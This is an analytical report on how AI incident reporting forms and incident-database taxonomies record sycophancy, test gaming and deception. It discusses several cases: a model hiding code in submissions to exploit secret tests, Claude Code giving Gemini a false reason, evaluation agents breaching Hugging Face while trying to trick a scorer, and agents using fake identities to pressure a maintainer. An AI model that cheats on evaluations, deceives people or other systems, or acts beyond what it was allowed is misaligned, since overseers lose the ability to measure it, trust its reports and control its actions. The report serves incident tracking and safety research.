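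That reading doesn't help much with test gaming. Sol's cheating could eventually lead to almost any type of harm. A reporter could stretch "public interest" to cover METR's lost measurement, but would more likely choose "other" and type something like "unreliable safety evaluation". A second evaluator might type "false assurance" for the same problem, and a count of harm types would put both under "other".

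A reporter would have no known harm to enter for Claude Code's false request to Gemini, because nobody knows what the video contained. "Other: none known" would be accurate. But reporters faced with a mandatory list of harms may well pick one, and the record would then show a type of harm without evidence for it. The form has no field for the reporter's confidence, but it requires supporting material, which readers can judge for themselves.

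### How the system contributed

Perset and colleagues offer six categories for how an AI system relates to an incident, and a reporter may choose more than one. They describe three as direct involvement: the system is the main cause, through a malfunction or an erroneous output; it contributes in a secondary way; or it fails to act on a problem it should have caught. The indirect categories are overreliance or intentional misuse by people, human error, and cases where the system works as intended but doesn't comply with the law.

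None of these quite describes a model that pursues its objective by means its developers did not want. The code that Sol hid in its submissions worked, so it is hard to call this a malfunction. "Direct cause" is still the closest answer if the spoiled measurement counts as the event.

A reporter might choose "human error" instead. The category includes development mistakes that lead to unintended outcomes, and Perset and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data. The GPT-4o update fits this description closely, since OpenAI chose the reward signal that apparently contributed to the flattery. The same argument could apply to nearly all test gaming, because someone built a grader that a model could exploit or rewarded the model for exploiting one. I don't think filing such cases this way is wrong, but it would put them in the same category as an employee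 entering the wrong setting.

The same flattery could also be classified as overreliance, which covers users who depend on a system too much and neglect proper oversight. The framework's example is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool. A user who believed ChatGPT's praise for a hopeless business plan similarly relied on it too much, though a user filing the report would probably not describe it that way. A reporter who chooses between "direct cause", "human error" and "overreliance" is also deciding whether to blame the model, the company or the customer.

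A separate checkbox covers incidents linked to the use of an AI system in an "unintended/wrongful way". Perset and colleagues presumably had human users in mind, but Claude Code used another AI system and got its help by giving a false reason. One reporter could tick the box for this, while another could leave it blank because no person misused anything. The "intentionality" field in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) is similarly ambiguous, because a reporter could think it asks whether the model deceived someone on purpose.

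### The model and its surroundings

A reporter would most naturally write "sycophancy" or "reward hacking" in the field for incidents linked to the AI model. The field has a checkbox and a short answer. Ticking the box records only that the model was involved, as it would if a facial recognition model mistook one face for another. The reporter has to use the short answer to say whether the model failed or cheated.

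A neighboring checkbox, for incidents linked to the interaction of several AI systems, better fits Claude Code's exchange with Gemini and the agents that worked together against Hugging Face. A closed field can therefore record some alignment-relevant misbehavior when it happens between AI systems.

The list of AI principles has 14 entries, including transparency, robustness, safety, accountability and human autonomy, but not honesty. A reporter could file deception under transparency, alongside complaints about companies that do not disclose their use of AI. Test gaming could go under robustness, because the model did not behave reliably under test conditions, or under accountability, because the cheating made the model harder to assess. Both choices are defensible, and the list has no "other" option where a reporter could explain the choice.

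The business functions include "research and development" and "monitoring and quality control". An evaluation by METR fits either description, so the form can record an event that happened in testing, even though it was designed largely around deployed systems. ChatGPT's users, however, were often asking about their private lives, which is not a business function.

A reporter rates the system's autonomy on four levels, from one that only supports people to one that acts without a human in the loop. The rating is useful for deception and test gaming, since an agent that acts alone has more opportunities for both. It is less useful for sycophancy, because ChatGPT could do harm even at the lowest level by influencing what users believed and then did themselves.

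The field for steps to reproduce an incident is optional free text, and it could be the most valuable one for demonstrated behavior. An evaluator can often give a model the same task again, which isn't possible with an incident such as a pedestrian's death. METR could describe the task, the access the model had and the exploit it found. However, one successful attempt is weak evidence of how often a model cheats, and the framework has no field for the number of trials. Some details would have to stay private, because publishing a secret test makes it useless. For the GPT-4o update, the steps would refer to a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

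### Filing the four cases

The entries below are ones that a well-informed reporter with no stake in the case might choose. An entry "fits" if a listed answer, or a plain yes or no, clearly describes the case. It is "forced" if the nearest answer is doubtful or misleading. "Free text" means the reporter must describe the important part in their own words.

| Field | GPT-4o update | Sol in METR's evaluation | Claude Code's request to Gemini | Hugging Face breach |
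|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the incident | Human error: fits | Direct cause: forced | Direct cause: forced | Direct cause: fits |
| Severity | Hazard: fits | Serious hazard: forced | Hazard: forced | Incident: fits |
| Harm type | Psychological: fits | Other, "unreliable evaluation": free text | Other, "none known": free text | Economic or property: fits |
| Wrongful use | No: fits | No: fits | Yes: forced | No: fits |
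| AI principle | Safety: fits | Robustness: forced | Transparency: forced | Digital security: fits |
| Business function | Other, "general use": free text | Research and development: fits | Other, "transcription": free text | Information security: fits |
| Link to the model | Yes, "flattered users": free text | Yes, "cheated on tasks": free text | Yes, "gave a false reason": free text | Yes, "tried to trick a scorer": free text |
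| Several AI systems | No: fits | No: fits | Yes: fits | Yes: fits |
| Autonomy | Lowest level: fits | Highest level: fits | Human on the loop: forced | Highest level: fits |
| Steps to reproduce | Prompts and model version: free text | Tasks and exploits: free text | The two requests: free text | Test setup and route of attack: free text |

Eight of the ten entries fit the Hugging Face breach, seven fit GPT-4o, four fit Sol and one fits Claude Code. This is roughly the order to expect from a form built around harm. The marks are judgments, and some of Claude Code's would improve if its user had published more about what happened.

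Seven entries fit the GPT-4o case, which is a surprisingly good result, but none of them mentions flattery. If a training mistake had made the chatbot insult its users instead, a reporter would probably choose the same seven answers, including a hazard caused by human error, possible psychological harm and the lowest level of autonomy. The records for these two opposite behaviors would then differ only in their text.

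Similarly, a security agent that entered the wrong network because of a faulty address list could produce the same eight answers as the breach, if it was working with other agents. The attempt to trick a scorer appears only in the text.

### What a search would find

An analyst cannot filter for test gaming because none of the lists include it as a value. Searches by the nearest categories would also return other kinds of cases. The last column gives invented examples of these.

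| Search by category | Which of the four it finds | What else it could return |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | GPT-4o | A stalker's deepfakes |
| Hazard or serious hazard | GPT-4o, Sol, Claude Code | A factory robot that nearly hits a worker |
| Research and development | Sol | A laboratory robot that spills chemicals |
| Transparency | Claude Code | A bank that won't explain an automated loan refusal |
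| Several AI systems | Claude Code, Hugging Face | Two trading programs that set off a crash |
| Highest autonomy | Sol, Hugging Face | A driverless taxi that hits a cyclist |
| Link to the model | All four | A mistaken facial recognition match |

Sol's evaluation and the Hugging Face breach both involved test gaming, but they appear together only in searches broad enough to include incidents involving driverless taxis or facial recognition. Combining filters would narrow the results, but no combination of these values would identify cheating.

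Better search tools could make up for some of this. The form requires a description, and a language model can read thousands of them and pick out those about cheating even when the reporters used different words. If every reporter wrote a full and candid account, the missing category would matter much less. But the software can only find what someone wrote, and a reporter filling in a form about harm has little reason to mention how a grader worked. Character limits on answers don't encourage it either.

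### Different reporters, different records

If Hugging Face had filled in the form on July 16, it would have left the AI system's name and developer blank, ticked "direct cause" and "incident", and chosen information security as the business function. It would have had no basis for linking the incident to a particular model.

A form from OpenAI a week later could have looked quite different. The business function would be research and development, since the agents were taking a test. OpenAI might add "human error" because the containment failed, tick the box linking the incident to the model, and explain in the short answer that the agents were gaming the test. It could also fill in the field for actions taken, which Perset and colleagues intend partly for the organization behind the system.

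Both reports would be correct, but a search for incidents in research and development would find only OpenAI's. Whether an analyst learned of a connection with testing would therefore depend on who filed the report. The mandatory submitter field helps because it records whether the report came from a developer, a user, an affected party or a regulator, so an analyst can take into account what the submitter could have known.

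The differences could be even greater with Claude Code. The user might report deception after reading through the assistant's activity. Google, looking only at its own side of the exchange, might see a request on behalf of people with hearing impairments, followed by a transcription, and find no incident to report.

Two neutral officials with the same documents could disagree about whether to choose "hazard" or "serious hazard", "robustness" or "accountability", and "direct cause" or "human error". Written coding rules and worked examples would reduce these disagreements. Perset and colleagues give an example for each kind of involvement, from a self-driving car that misreads road signals to a fraud detector that misses suspicious payments. None involves a system that gets around a test or lies about its work.

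### Whether a minimum is enough

Perset and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their framework leaves things out. They describe it as a common basis that complements national systems, and expect authorities to adapt it, for instance by making more fields mandatory. They also wanted it to be concise enough for anyone to use. A member of the public can probably answer seven questions about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, but a form with a page on reward hacking would put many people off.

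The OECD framework allows reports of misbehavior. A reporter can already describe anything in the text, and a country could add a list of behaviors without breaking any of the OECD's rules.

This answer is less convincing for comparison between countries, which is the main reason to have a common framework. If France added a category for "deception" and Japan added one for "unfaithful output", each could count its own cases, but the two counts would be hard to combine. Perset and colleagues argue that variations in reporting can be informative because they reveal how different countries see incidents. That may be true of differences in what countries choose to report, but incompatible names for the same behavior would probably be less informative.

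Perset and colleagues also warn that aligning reporting systems after countries have built them would be costly and inefficient. They use this to argue for adopting a common framework early, but the warning applies equally to any category the framework leaves for later.

### Adoption so far

The framework is voluntary. Its entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), lists it as active and non-binding and leaves the field for participating countries blank. The blank field is only weak evidence that no country has adopted the framework, because the entry dates from July 2025, a few months after publication, and a government could use the form without anyone updating the catalogue. In the more recent *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes that the infrastructure for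 collecting and sharing incident data at scale does not yet exist, and he devotes a section to why governments are not collecting AI incidents.

The plan to test the form on the AI Incidents Monitor has moved slowly. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing a way for outsiders to submit reports. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) analyzes the monitor's data as media reports. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page, undated but still online in September 2026, also describes the monitor as tracking incidents in the press. Outsiders therefore probably cannot file reports yet, although the page may be out of date.

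For now, a language model fills in many of the fields. According to the OECD's 2025 description of its method, OpenAI's o3-mini writes the summary and chooses the harm type, severity and other labels from three news articles about each event. It can't get information from the evaluator or the developer, so the record shows how a model gamed an evaluation only if one of those articles mentioned it.

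The framework has had more influence on standards. McGregor credits it with starting the work on AI incident reporting at ETSI and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ETSI published its specifications in March 2026, and the second part turns the OECD's form into a machine-readable record with 30 fields, one for each of the 29 criteria and one for the version number. Software built around this record will have a field for the type of harm but none for the type of misbehavior.

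The first part of ETSI's series describes a decentralized directory in which organizations can list different record formats, which ETSI calls containers. The series includes a separate container for security. In principle, someone could publish another container for model behavior without changing the common one.

The international standard is still a draft. Garris, who edits it, explains in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the OECD presented its framework in spring 2025 to the joint AI standards committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and asked the committee to make it an international standard. The working version Garris describes has 36 data elements, and the largest group covers the harm. The draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", so near misses also count as incidents. That wording could be easier to meet than the OECD's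 "plausibly".

Garris also presents the scope as deliberately narrow. He contrasts the standard's "harm-related incidents" with the "emerging AI incident types" that a broader workshop was considering. The draft's guiding principle is compatibility with the OECD's framework, so the existing harm fields will probably stay. But the committee has still gone beyond the original 29 elements, and the draft has several stages left to pass before its target date of October 2027.

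The European Commission (2025) has also drawn on the framework. In draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under the AI Act, it says it seeks to align with the OECD's approach "wherever possible". It published a draft reporting template with the guidance and stated the same aim. If regulators and software makers settle on the OECD's fields, adding one for behavior later will mean changing their forms, databases and perhaps the guidance that companies follow.

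## What the incident databases' categories can express

The OECD wrote its form for reports that governments may collect in future. The public databases already hold well over a thousand incidents, and people have spent years sorting them with taxonomies, or sets of categories. Unlike the OECD's form, some of these taxonomies have a category for a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

The AI Incident Database has no single official taxonomy. Outside contributors supply taxonomies and remain responsible for them, and the database's *List of taxonomies* includes three that contributors have applied to incidents. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify harms from those that classify causes. Misbehavior without a victim should fit better in a taxonomy of causes, because a model that cheats on a test has still done something that can be classified, even if nobody was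 harmed.

### Sorting by harm

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) created a harm taxonomy for the database. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) defines tangible harm as observable, verifiable and definitive, and intangible harm as harm that nobody can observe directly or that has no material or physical effect. CSET also distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur.

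Sycophancy could be classed as a tangible or intangible harm, depending on what the user does next. If a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan and the user loses money on it, the harm is tangible, but any harm from merely continuing to believe in the plan is intangible. A loss caused by a chatbot getting an exchange rate wrong would also be labelled tangible.

CSET counts an event as AI harm only if it has the four elements listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. Annotators do not need to know the victim's name. According to the database, it is enough that someone could in theory identify a specific victim, but a class of people that an annotator can only describe does not count. An annotator could argue either way about the GPT-4o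 update. Particular users may well have suffered harm, and their conversations would show who they were, but so far the only available description of them is "some of ChatGPT's users".

Sol's cheating would not qualify as AI harm unless METR's lost measurement counts, but CSET's annotators also label incidents outside their definition, and some of their fields suit evaluations quite well. These fields record whether an event was a test or demonstration, whether it was run by developers and researchers or by users, and whether the conditions were controlled or operational. Sol's evaluation was a test by researchers in controlled conditions. A driverless car's collision with a barrier on a closed track would get the same labels if researchers were running the trial. The breach of Hugging Face would be harder to label, because the test was supposed to be controlled but the agents left it.

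An early version of the taxonomy had a field for near misses. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows the results for 100 incidents: harm in 41, a near miss in 15, and 44 unclear. Near misses were 27% of the 56 incidents that the annotators could decide. Two annotators classified each incident independently and others reviewed their work, so the large unclear group is probably due more to thin source material than to careless reading. The field had no option for an event that neither caused harm nor came close to it.

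The AIAAIC Repository also starts from harm. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes its taxonomy as human-centered. The taxonomy draws on more than 2,000 incidents to map harms that technical frameworks often miss, including harm to people who never used the system. It should work for sycophancy when a user or a user's family is harmed. It is less useful for Claude Code's false story or Sol's cheating, where the target was a machine.

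Popchanovska and colleagues sort incidents by what people did in response. They found explicit countermeasures in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update could go under their heading for restrictions on systems and features, but a company's withdrawal of a chatbot for leaking customer data would go there too.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has tags for the type of harm, the people affected, the system's autonomy and its task. One record covers students who used smart glasses and AI models to cheat on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its tags include accountability, reputational and public interest harm, and the highest level of autonomy, which seems wrong because a student has to wear the glasses to the exam. Sol's evaluation, in which the model cheated, could reasonably get several of the same tags, which would group it with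 the students' cheating.

The OECD monitor's hazard tag is more useful for behavior that has hurt nobody. The monitor applied it to a harmless simulated demonstration of Namib, an autonomous electronic warfare system, and gave that record no harm type. This avoids a problem with the OECD's form, which requires reporters to choose a type of harm even for a hazard.

Each record also has a machine-written explanation of its status. One record covers a warning that AI agents could gain access to too much personal data, and the OECD monitor tagged it "hazard" because "no realized harm or incident is described". METR's report on Sol might qualify for a similar reason, but the tag would mean only that harm could follow. Namib and the data warning have the same tag, and neither involved a model that cheated or lied.

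### Sorting by cause

CSET's early taxonomy also had a field for causes within the AI system. Annotators could choose "robustness" when the system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, "assurance" when people could not adequately monitor or control it, and "specification" when its behavior "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc".

This is close to a definition of alignment-relevant misbehavior. GPT-4o flattered users against OpenAI's wishes, Sol exploited tests that METR wanted it to take honestly, and Claude Code hid a refusal from its user. All three fit this description, which doesn't require showing harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit both "specification" and "assurance".

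The "specification" category covers much more than deception. Annotators chose it for 45 of the 100 incidents, more than any other cause. The systems in that set included recommendation engines and self-driving cars, and the developers included Google, Amazon and Tesla. A recommendation engine that promotes conspiracy videos because they keep people watching would count, and so would a model that lies about its work. Someone looking for deceptive models would have to read all 45 records.

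The same version had a field for intent, but it recorded the intent of people. An incident was "deliberate or expected" if the system acted roughly as someone responsible for it expected, and an "accident" if the harm came from unexpected behavior. If a model lied to its user to get a task done, the incident would normally be classified as an accident, so filtering for deliberate incidents would be a poor way to look for deception by models. Annotators found only four deliberate incidents in the 100.

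*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET study, also treats intent as belonging to developers, users and attackers. Of its six mechanisms, three involve intentional harm: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using AI in a particular setting. Deception by a model would most naturally go under AI failures, which Hoffmann defines as errors, malfunctions or bias. She also points out that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents. The same may be true of much of the harm from sycophancy.

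The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, or GMF, goes into more technical detail. Its annotators record what the system was for, which methods it used and what went wrong. They mark each label as "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows the most common technical failures:

| Known failures | Incidents | Potential failures | Incidents |
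|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

These are mostly problems with systems that recognize faces, drive cars or predict outcomes from data. "Misinformation generation hazard" could cover both a chatbot's lie to a user and an honest mistake such as a wrong date. "Unsafe exposure or access" fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would fit a badly configured customer database just as well.

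Test gaming is harder to place. "Generalization failure" usually means that a system performs badly on data unlike its training data, but Sol's exploits worked. One could still use the term on the grounds that the model learned to get high scores instead of learning to do the tasks. None of the common values describes sycophancy. A rarer value on the full list may suit these behaviors better.

GMF's markers would help with deception, because outsiders often cannot tell a lie from an error. An annotator could label Claude Code's request "potential", quote the passage from the user's post that supports the label, and explain the choice in a comment so that another researcher could check the reasoning.

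Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed GMF this way because outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an incident, so experts have to infer them from public reports. This is sometimes less of a problem for test gaming. For example, METR described how Sol extracted the expected answers, and an annotator who read that description would know more about the failure than annotators usually know about, say, a car crash.

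### Who caused it, and whether they meant to

The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects and organizes descriptions of AI risks. It has two parts. The causal part records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents, which software labelled automatically:

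| Question | Most common answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | After deployment: 958 | Before deployment: 22 | 8 |

An annotator could classify the GPT-4o update as a human cause, for the same reason that "human error" fits it on the OECD's form. An annotator who focused on what the chatbot wrote would choose AI as the cause. The flattery was unintentional and came after deployment.

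Intent is hard to classify because its definition depends on whether an outcome was expected "from pursuing a goal", without specifying whose goal. Sol hid code in its submissions to learn about the secret tests, which was an expected result of pursuing a high score but an unexpected result of OpenAI's effort to build a useful coding model. The same ambiguity applies to the false story Claude Code told Gemini.

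The totals suggest that the combination of "AI" and "intentional" is not a good way to find deception and test gaming, though it would be if annotators consistently judged intent by the model's goal. The table allows humans or "other" to be the cause of at most 289 of the 416 intentional incidents, so AI must be the cause listed for at least 127. The repository's other taxonomy has a category for AI systems that pursue their own goals, but it can hold at most eight of the 988 incidents, as explained below. Nearly all of the 127 must therefore be something else. Many are presumably scams and deepfakes, where a person meant to do harm and the software labeled the AI as the cause.

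Timing is a more practical filter for finding incidents that occurred during evaluations. Only 22 incidents, about 2%, happened before deployment, few enough to read in an afternoon. But the filter would miss evaluations of models already in use, and the Hugging Face breach involved both a released model and an unreleased one.

### A category for goals that conflict with people's

The repository's domain taxonomy has seven domains:

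- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The MIT taxonomy now has 24 subdomains, although the AI Incident Database still describes 23. Sidhu and colleagues group the taxonomy with others that classify harm, and most of its subdomains do. Subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is an exception. Its definition covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, and it mentions reward hacking and deception.

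However, it doesn't treat them as separate behaviors. It lists reward hacking as one way people may introduce misaligned behavior during design and development, and deception as a capability that a misaligned system might use, for example to seek power. Sol's cheating still fits, because it went against what METR and OpenAI wanted. Claude Code's false request and the GPT-4o update also fit, as would an agent that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down. A researcher could use the category to find misalignment, but would then have to sort flattery from cheating by hand.

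Each behavior could also plausibly go in another subdomain. Subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust an AI too much or become emotionally dependent on it, so a flattering chatbot could go there. Subdomain 1.2 covers harmful advice and encouragement, which would fit the case of the ChatGPT user who asked for affirmations about hunger. A false statement to a user could go under 3.1, "false or misleading information", although the definition is limited to information that an AI spreads "inadvertently". An annotator who thinks of Sol's cheating as unreliable performance might put it under 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". The word "cheating" appears under 4.3, but that subdomain covers people who use AI for fraud, scams or plagiarism.

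According to the published totals, subdomain 7.1 has at most eight of the 988 incidents, or less than 1%. Domain 7 has 261 incidents, and 253 of those are in 7.3, which leaves eight for 7.1 and the other subdomains. Overreliance has at most 40, the combined total for domains 5 and 6.

MIT's own tracker covers more incidents, 1,600 according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. The *AI Incident Tracker* reports, in the text beside its charts for the 24 subdomains, that the overwhelming majority of domain 7 incidents are again in 7.3. The distribution within domain 7 is therefore much the same in the larger set, at least up to 2025, the last year those charts cover.

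Such a small number could mean that misaligned behavior rarely leads to incidents, that the database rarely includes it, or that the software classifies it as poor performance. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations. The last would be easy to test by reading the 253 incidents in 7.3 and looking for models that did the wrong thing competently.

The table below shows where each behavior would most likely be classified. The last column gives examples, some invented, of unrelated cases that could get one of the same labels.

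| Taxonomy | Sycophancy | Test gaming | Deception | Could share a label with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, harm | Whatever injury followed | Test in controlled conditions | Whatever injury followed | A crash on a test track |
| CSET, early causes | Specification | Specification | Specification | A video site that promotes conspiracies |
| GMF, common failures | No close match | Generalization failure, doubtfully | Misinformation generation hazard | A chatbot that gets a date wrong |
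| MIT, causal | Human or AI, unintentional | AI, intent unclear | AI, intent unclear | A scam with a cloned voice |
| MIT, domain | 5.1 or 7.1 | 7.1 or 7.3 | 3.1 or 7.1 | A translation program that fails on slang |
| AIAAIC | Harm to the user | Depends on who was harmed | Harm to the person deceived | Any other cause of the same harm |
| OECD monitor | Psychological harm, or a hazard | Hazard | Hazard, or the harm that followed | A weapons demonstration |

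### How the AI Incident Database files the cases

The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face breach as Incident 1604. Its *AI agent systems* page titles the incident "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation" and attaches 12 source reports. The title describes the damage and the setting but not the attempt to cheat. The database lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and a harmed party.

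In his roundup of incidents added from May to July 2026, Atherton puts the breach in a group of 11 incidents covering agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The others include criminals using a language model to run ransomware and a Meta support bot that reportedly helped people take over Instagram accounts. Someone interested in test gaming would have to pick the breach out from cases like these. Atherton stresses that his groups are editorial and do not measure how often anything happens.

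The database's house style makes motives less likely to appear. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state the harm or failure concretely in the title, to usually leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description, and not to speculate about motives. This is sensible advice for a database built largely on press reports. But test gaming differs from an ordinary break-in mostly in its motive, and both OpenAI and independent investigators had documented the motive for Incident 1604, so an editor could attribute the finding to them without speculating.

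A web search on December 4, 2026 found no record of the GPT-4o update itself in the database, but searches can miss pages, so this is weak evidence that none exists. The database does include Incident 1569, in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide. The incident is dated March 28, 2025, almost four weeks before OpenAI began rolling out the update. Atherton files it under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks, together with cases where people allegedly used ChatGPT to plan attacks.

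The title of Incident 1569 partly captures the behavior, because "reinforced" fairly describes what a sycophantic chatbot does to a delusion. The title of Incident 1506, about a Pittsburgh man accused of stalking women, contains the same verb. A search for "reinforced" would find both but miss Incident 1491, whose title only mentions someone's use of ChatGPT in connection with a delusional state before a homicide.

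METR's evaluation of Sol isn't among the 11 incidents in Atherton's group for agentic systems, although he may have filed it elsewhere or added it after July. The database lists Claude Code as a system involved in other incidents, including a cyber espionage campaign. Under the editors' rules, Claude Code's request to Gemini could be classed at most as an issue, which would have no incident title to search for.

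Several other records show that editors do describe conduct when the story is about an agent. The table paraphrases their titles.

| Incident | Conduct in the title | Damage in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 1152, Replit | Unauthorized, destructive commands during a code freeze | Loss of production data |
| 1542, OpenClaw | Tried to delete emails despite commands to stop | None |
| 1613, Claude Mythos Preview | Posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites | None |
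| 1633, Anthropic and OpenAI agents | Unsanctioned actions on the live internet during UK government tests | None |
| 1751, an Anthropic agent | Submitted a made-up homicide tip to police | None |

These titles are more useful for studying misbehavior than the taxonomies are. Four of the five mention no damage, and words such as "unauthorized", "unsanctioned" and "despite" show that the agent went beyond what someone had allowed. But the titles are free text, and an editor with different habits might have called Incident 1633 a security breach.

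The false tip also shows how the database can tag deception. The database's editors listed "epistemic integrity" among the harmed interests, so readers can find the incident using a tag close to its subject. But Incident 1201, about criminals who used Anthropic's models for extortion and ransomware, has the same tag. The tag therefore covers damage to people's access to reliable information, whether a model or a criminal caused it.

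System-type tags have a similar limit. The page for AI agent systems groups the espionage campaign, in which people allegedly directed Claude Code against about 30 targets, with three Anthropic evaluations in which models reached real companies. In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was probably real, while in another, a research model stopped once it recognized this. That difference matters a great deal for judging whether a model can be trusted, but it appears only in the descriptions.

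### Labels on only part of the database

Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the full AI Incident Database. By October 2025, CSET had annotated just over 200 incidents. It did this work between June 2022 and June 2024, before any of the four cases. CSET's fields for controlled tests might suit Sol's evaluation, but its annotations include no events from 2026. The MIT labels on the database's site cover only 988 incidents, while the incident numbers have passed 1,800.

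Searches by label are misleading because they return only incidents that an annotator has examined. If a search returns nothing, the database may contain no such cases, or nobody may have labelled them. Combining a harm label from CSET with a cause label from GMF makes the problem worse, because only incidents with both sets of labels can appear. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can be useful together because they address different questions. This is true in principle, but annotators must apply the taxonomies to the same incidents.

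To get around incomplete labels, Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that her six mechanisms still held for newer cases. Sampling works well for common problems but not for rare ones. If eight of 988 incidents involved misaligned goals, a random sample of 200 would contain one or two on average, and about one sample in five would contain none.

MIT has gone further than the other contributors. Its AI Risk Initiative says on its own site that language models have classified all the database's incidents using both MIT taxonomies. This qualifies the claim by Sidhu and colleagues, although these labels are on a different site from the database and new incidents keep arriving. Simon Mylius, who produced the MIT labels on the database's site, told TIME that the lack of a comprehensive structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets".

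It is still uncertain how far the automatic labels can be trusted. For its June 2026 update, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had two experts classify 10 incidents independently and then agree on final answers, which it compared with those of eight language models. On the subdomains, the best models matched the final answers about as often as the experts had matched each other. But with only 10 incidents, each one moves the score by ten percentage points. Only two of them came from domain 7, and 7.1 has so few cases that the sample may not have included one. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether models, or people, can recognize misaligned behavior in an incident report.

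The study also required exactly one category per taxonomy for each incident. The Hugging Face breach could reasonably be classified as 7.1, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not want, or as 4.2, which covers cyberattacks. If the software assigned it to 4.2, a search for misalignment would miss it. MIT suggests that future work could score every category for relevance, which would allow the breach to have both labels.

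Automatic classification also makes it easier to label old incidents for behavior that the current categories leave out. Sidhu and colleagues worry that taxonomies must change as technology does, and that each revision makes old and new records harder to compare. A language model can relabel a thousand incidents after a revision, which few people would do by hand. MIT already plans to reclassify its whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. If MIT added separate categories for sycophancy, test gaming and deception, the software could apply them to every existing incident, as long as the source reports describe what the model did.

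## One incident or many: recording a recurring tendency

Better labels would help researchers find incidents that involved flattery or cheating, but not measure how often a model does either. An incident is an event with a date, a place and usually a victim, so the OECD's form includes a question about when it first occurred. Sycophancy and test gaming are mostly tendencies, measured by the share of conversations or test runs in which the behavior appears.

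A chatbot that praises one hopeless business plan may have done so by chance. But if it praises 30 of 100 such plans and the previous version praised 10, the model has probably become more sycophantic. Deception can also be a single event or a tendency. Claude Code is known to have told Gemini a false story once, and nobody has measured how often it does this when another model refuses a request.

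### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a hacking challenge. It tested seven models over 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

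The number of incidents depends on the counting rule:

| What counts as one incident | Total |
|---|---|
| An evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned action | 1 |
| A run in which an agent took unsanctioned action | 10 |
| An unsanctioned action | 19 |

AISI declared a single security incident. It writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", because they clustered into a few connected behaviors and came mostly from one agent's sustained activity. The AI Incident Database also has one record, Incident 1633. But AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, refers to "19 instances", and someone relying on that sentence could reasonably record 19 incidents.

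All three totals are correct, but only the number of runs with misbehavior gives a rate that is easy to interpret. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. One could also divide the 19 actions by 122, but the result would depend on how an analyst separates one action from the next, and a single agent that took many such actions could raise it.

The 8% pools all seven models, so it still doesn't describe any one of them. AISI's figures allow a better comparison because they can be split by model. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one run, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must account for the remaining nine runs.

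| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Mythos 5 misbehaved about seven times as often as Sol by this measure. Counting actions would make the ratio 17 to 2. In the AI Incident Database the two models share one record, so a count of incidents would show no difference between them.

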